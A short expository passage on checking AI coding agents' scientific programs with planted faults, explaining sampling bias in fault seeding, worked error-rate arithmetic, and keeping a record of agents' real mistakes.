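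The calculation assumes that the 60 faults are a random sample of the faults in question. It fails if the tester kept adding tests until they caught all 60, because the tests are then fitted to those faults. The tester should plant a fresh set after finishing the tests. Even then, the 5% applies only to faults like those planted. If the planted faults were all plus signs changed to minus signs, the result is weak evidence of how often the tests would miss a misread definition.

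This difference can matter a lot. In the study by Hamdi and colleagues, 27% of the programs that agents submitted after their own checks were wrong. Suppose a scientist's agent has the same error rate and her own tests pass every correct program. If her tests miss 5% of the wrong programs, about 1.8% of the programs that pass will be wrong. If they catch nearly all the planted faults but miss half of the agent's real mistakes, about 16% of the programs that pass will be wrong.

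A laboratory could get a more realistic estimate by saving the incorrect programs its agents write and running its tests on them. Nguyen's log of 15 problems in his cosmology project is a small example of the record this would require. The laboratory would have to add to the collection whenever it changed models, because a new model may make different mistakes.
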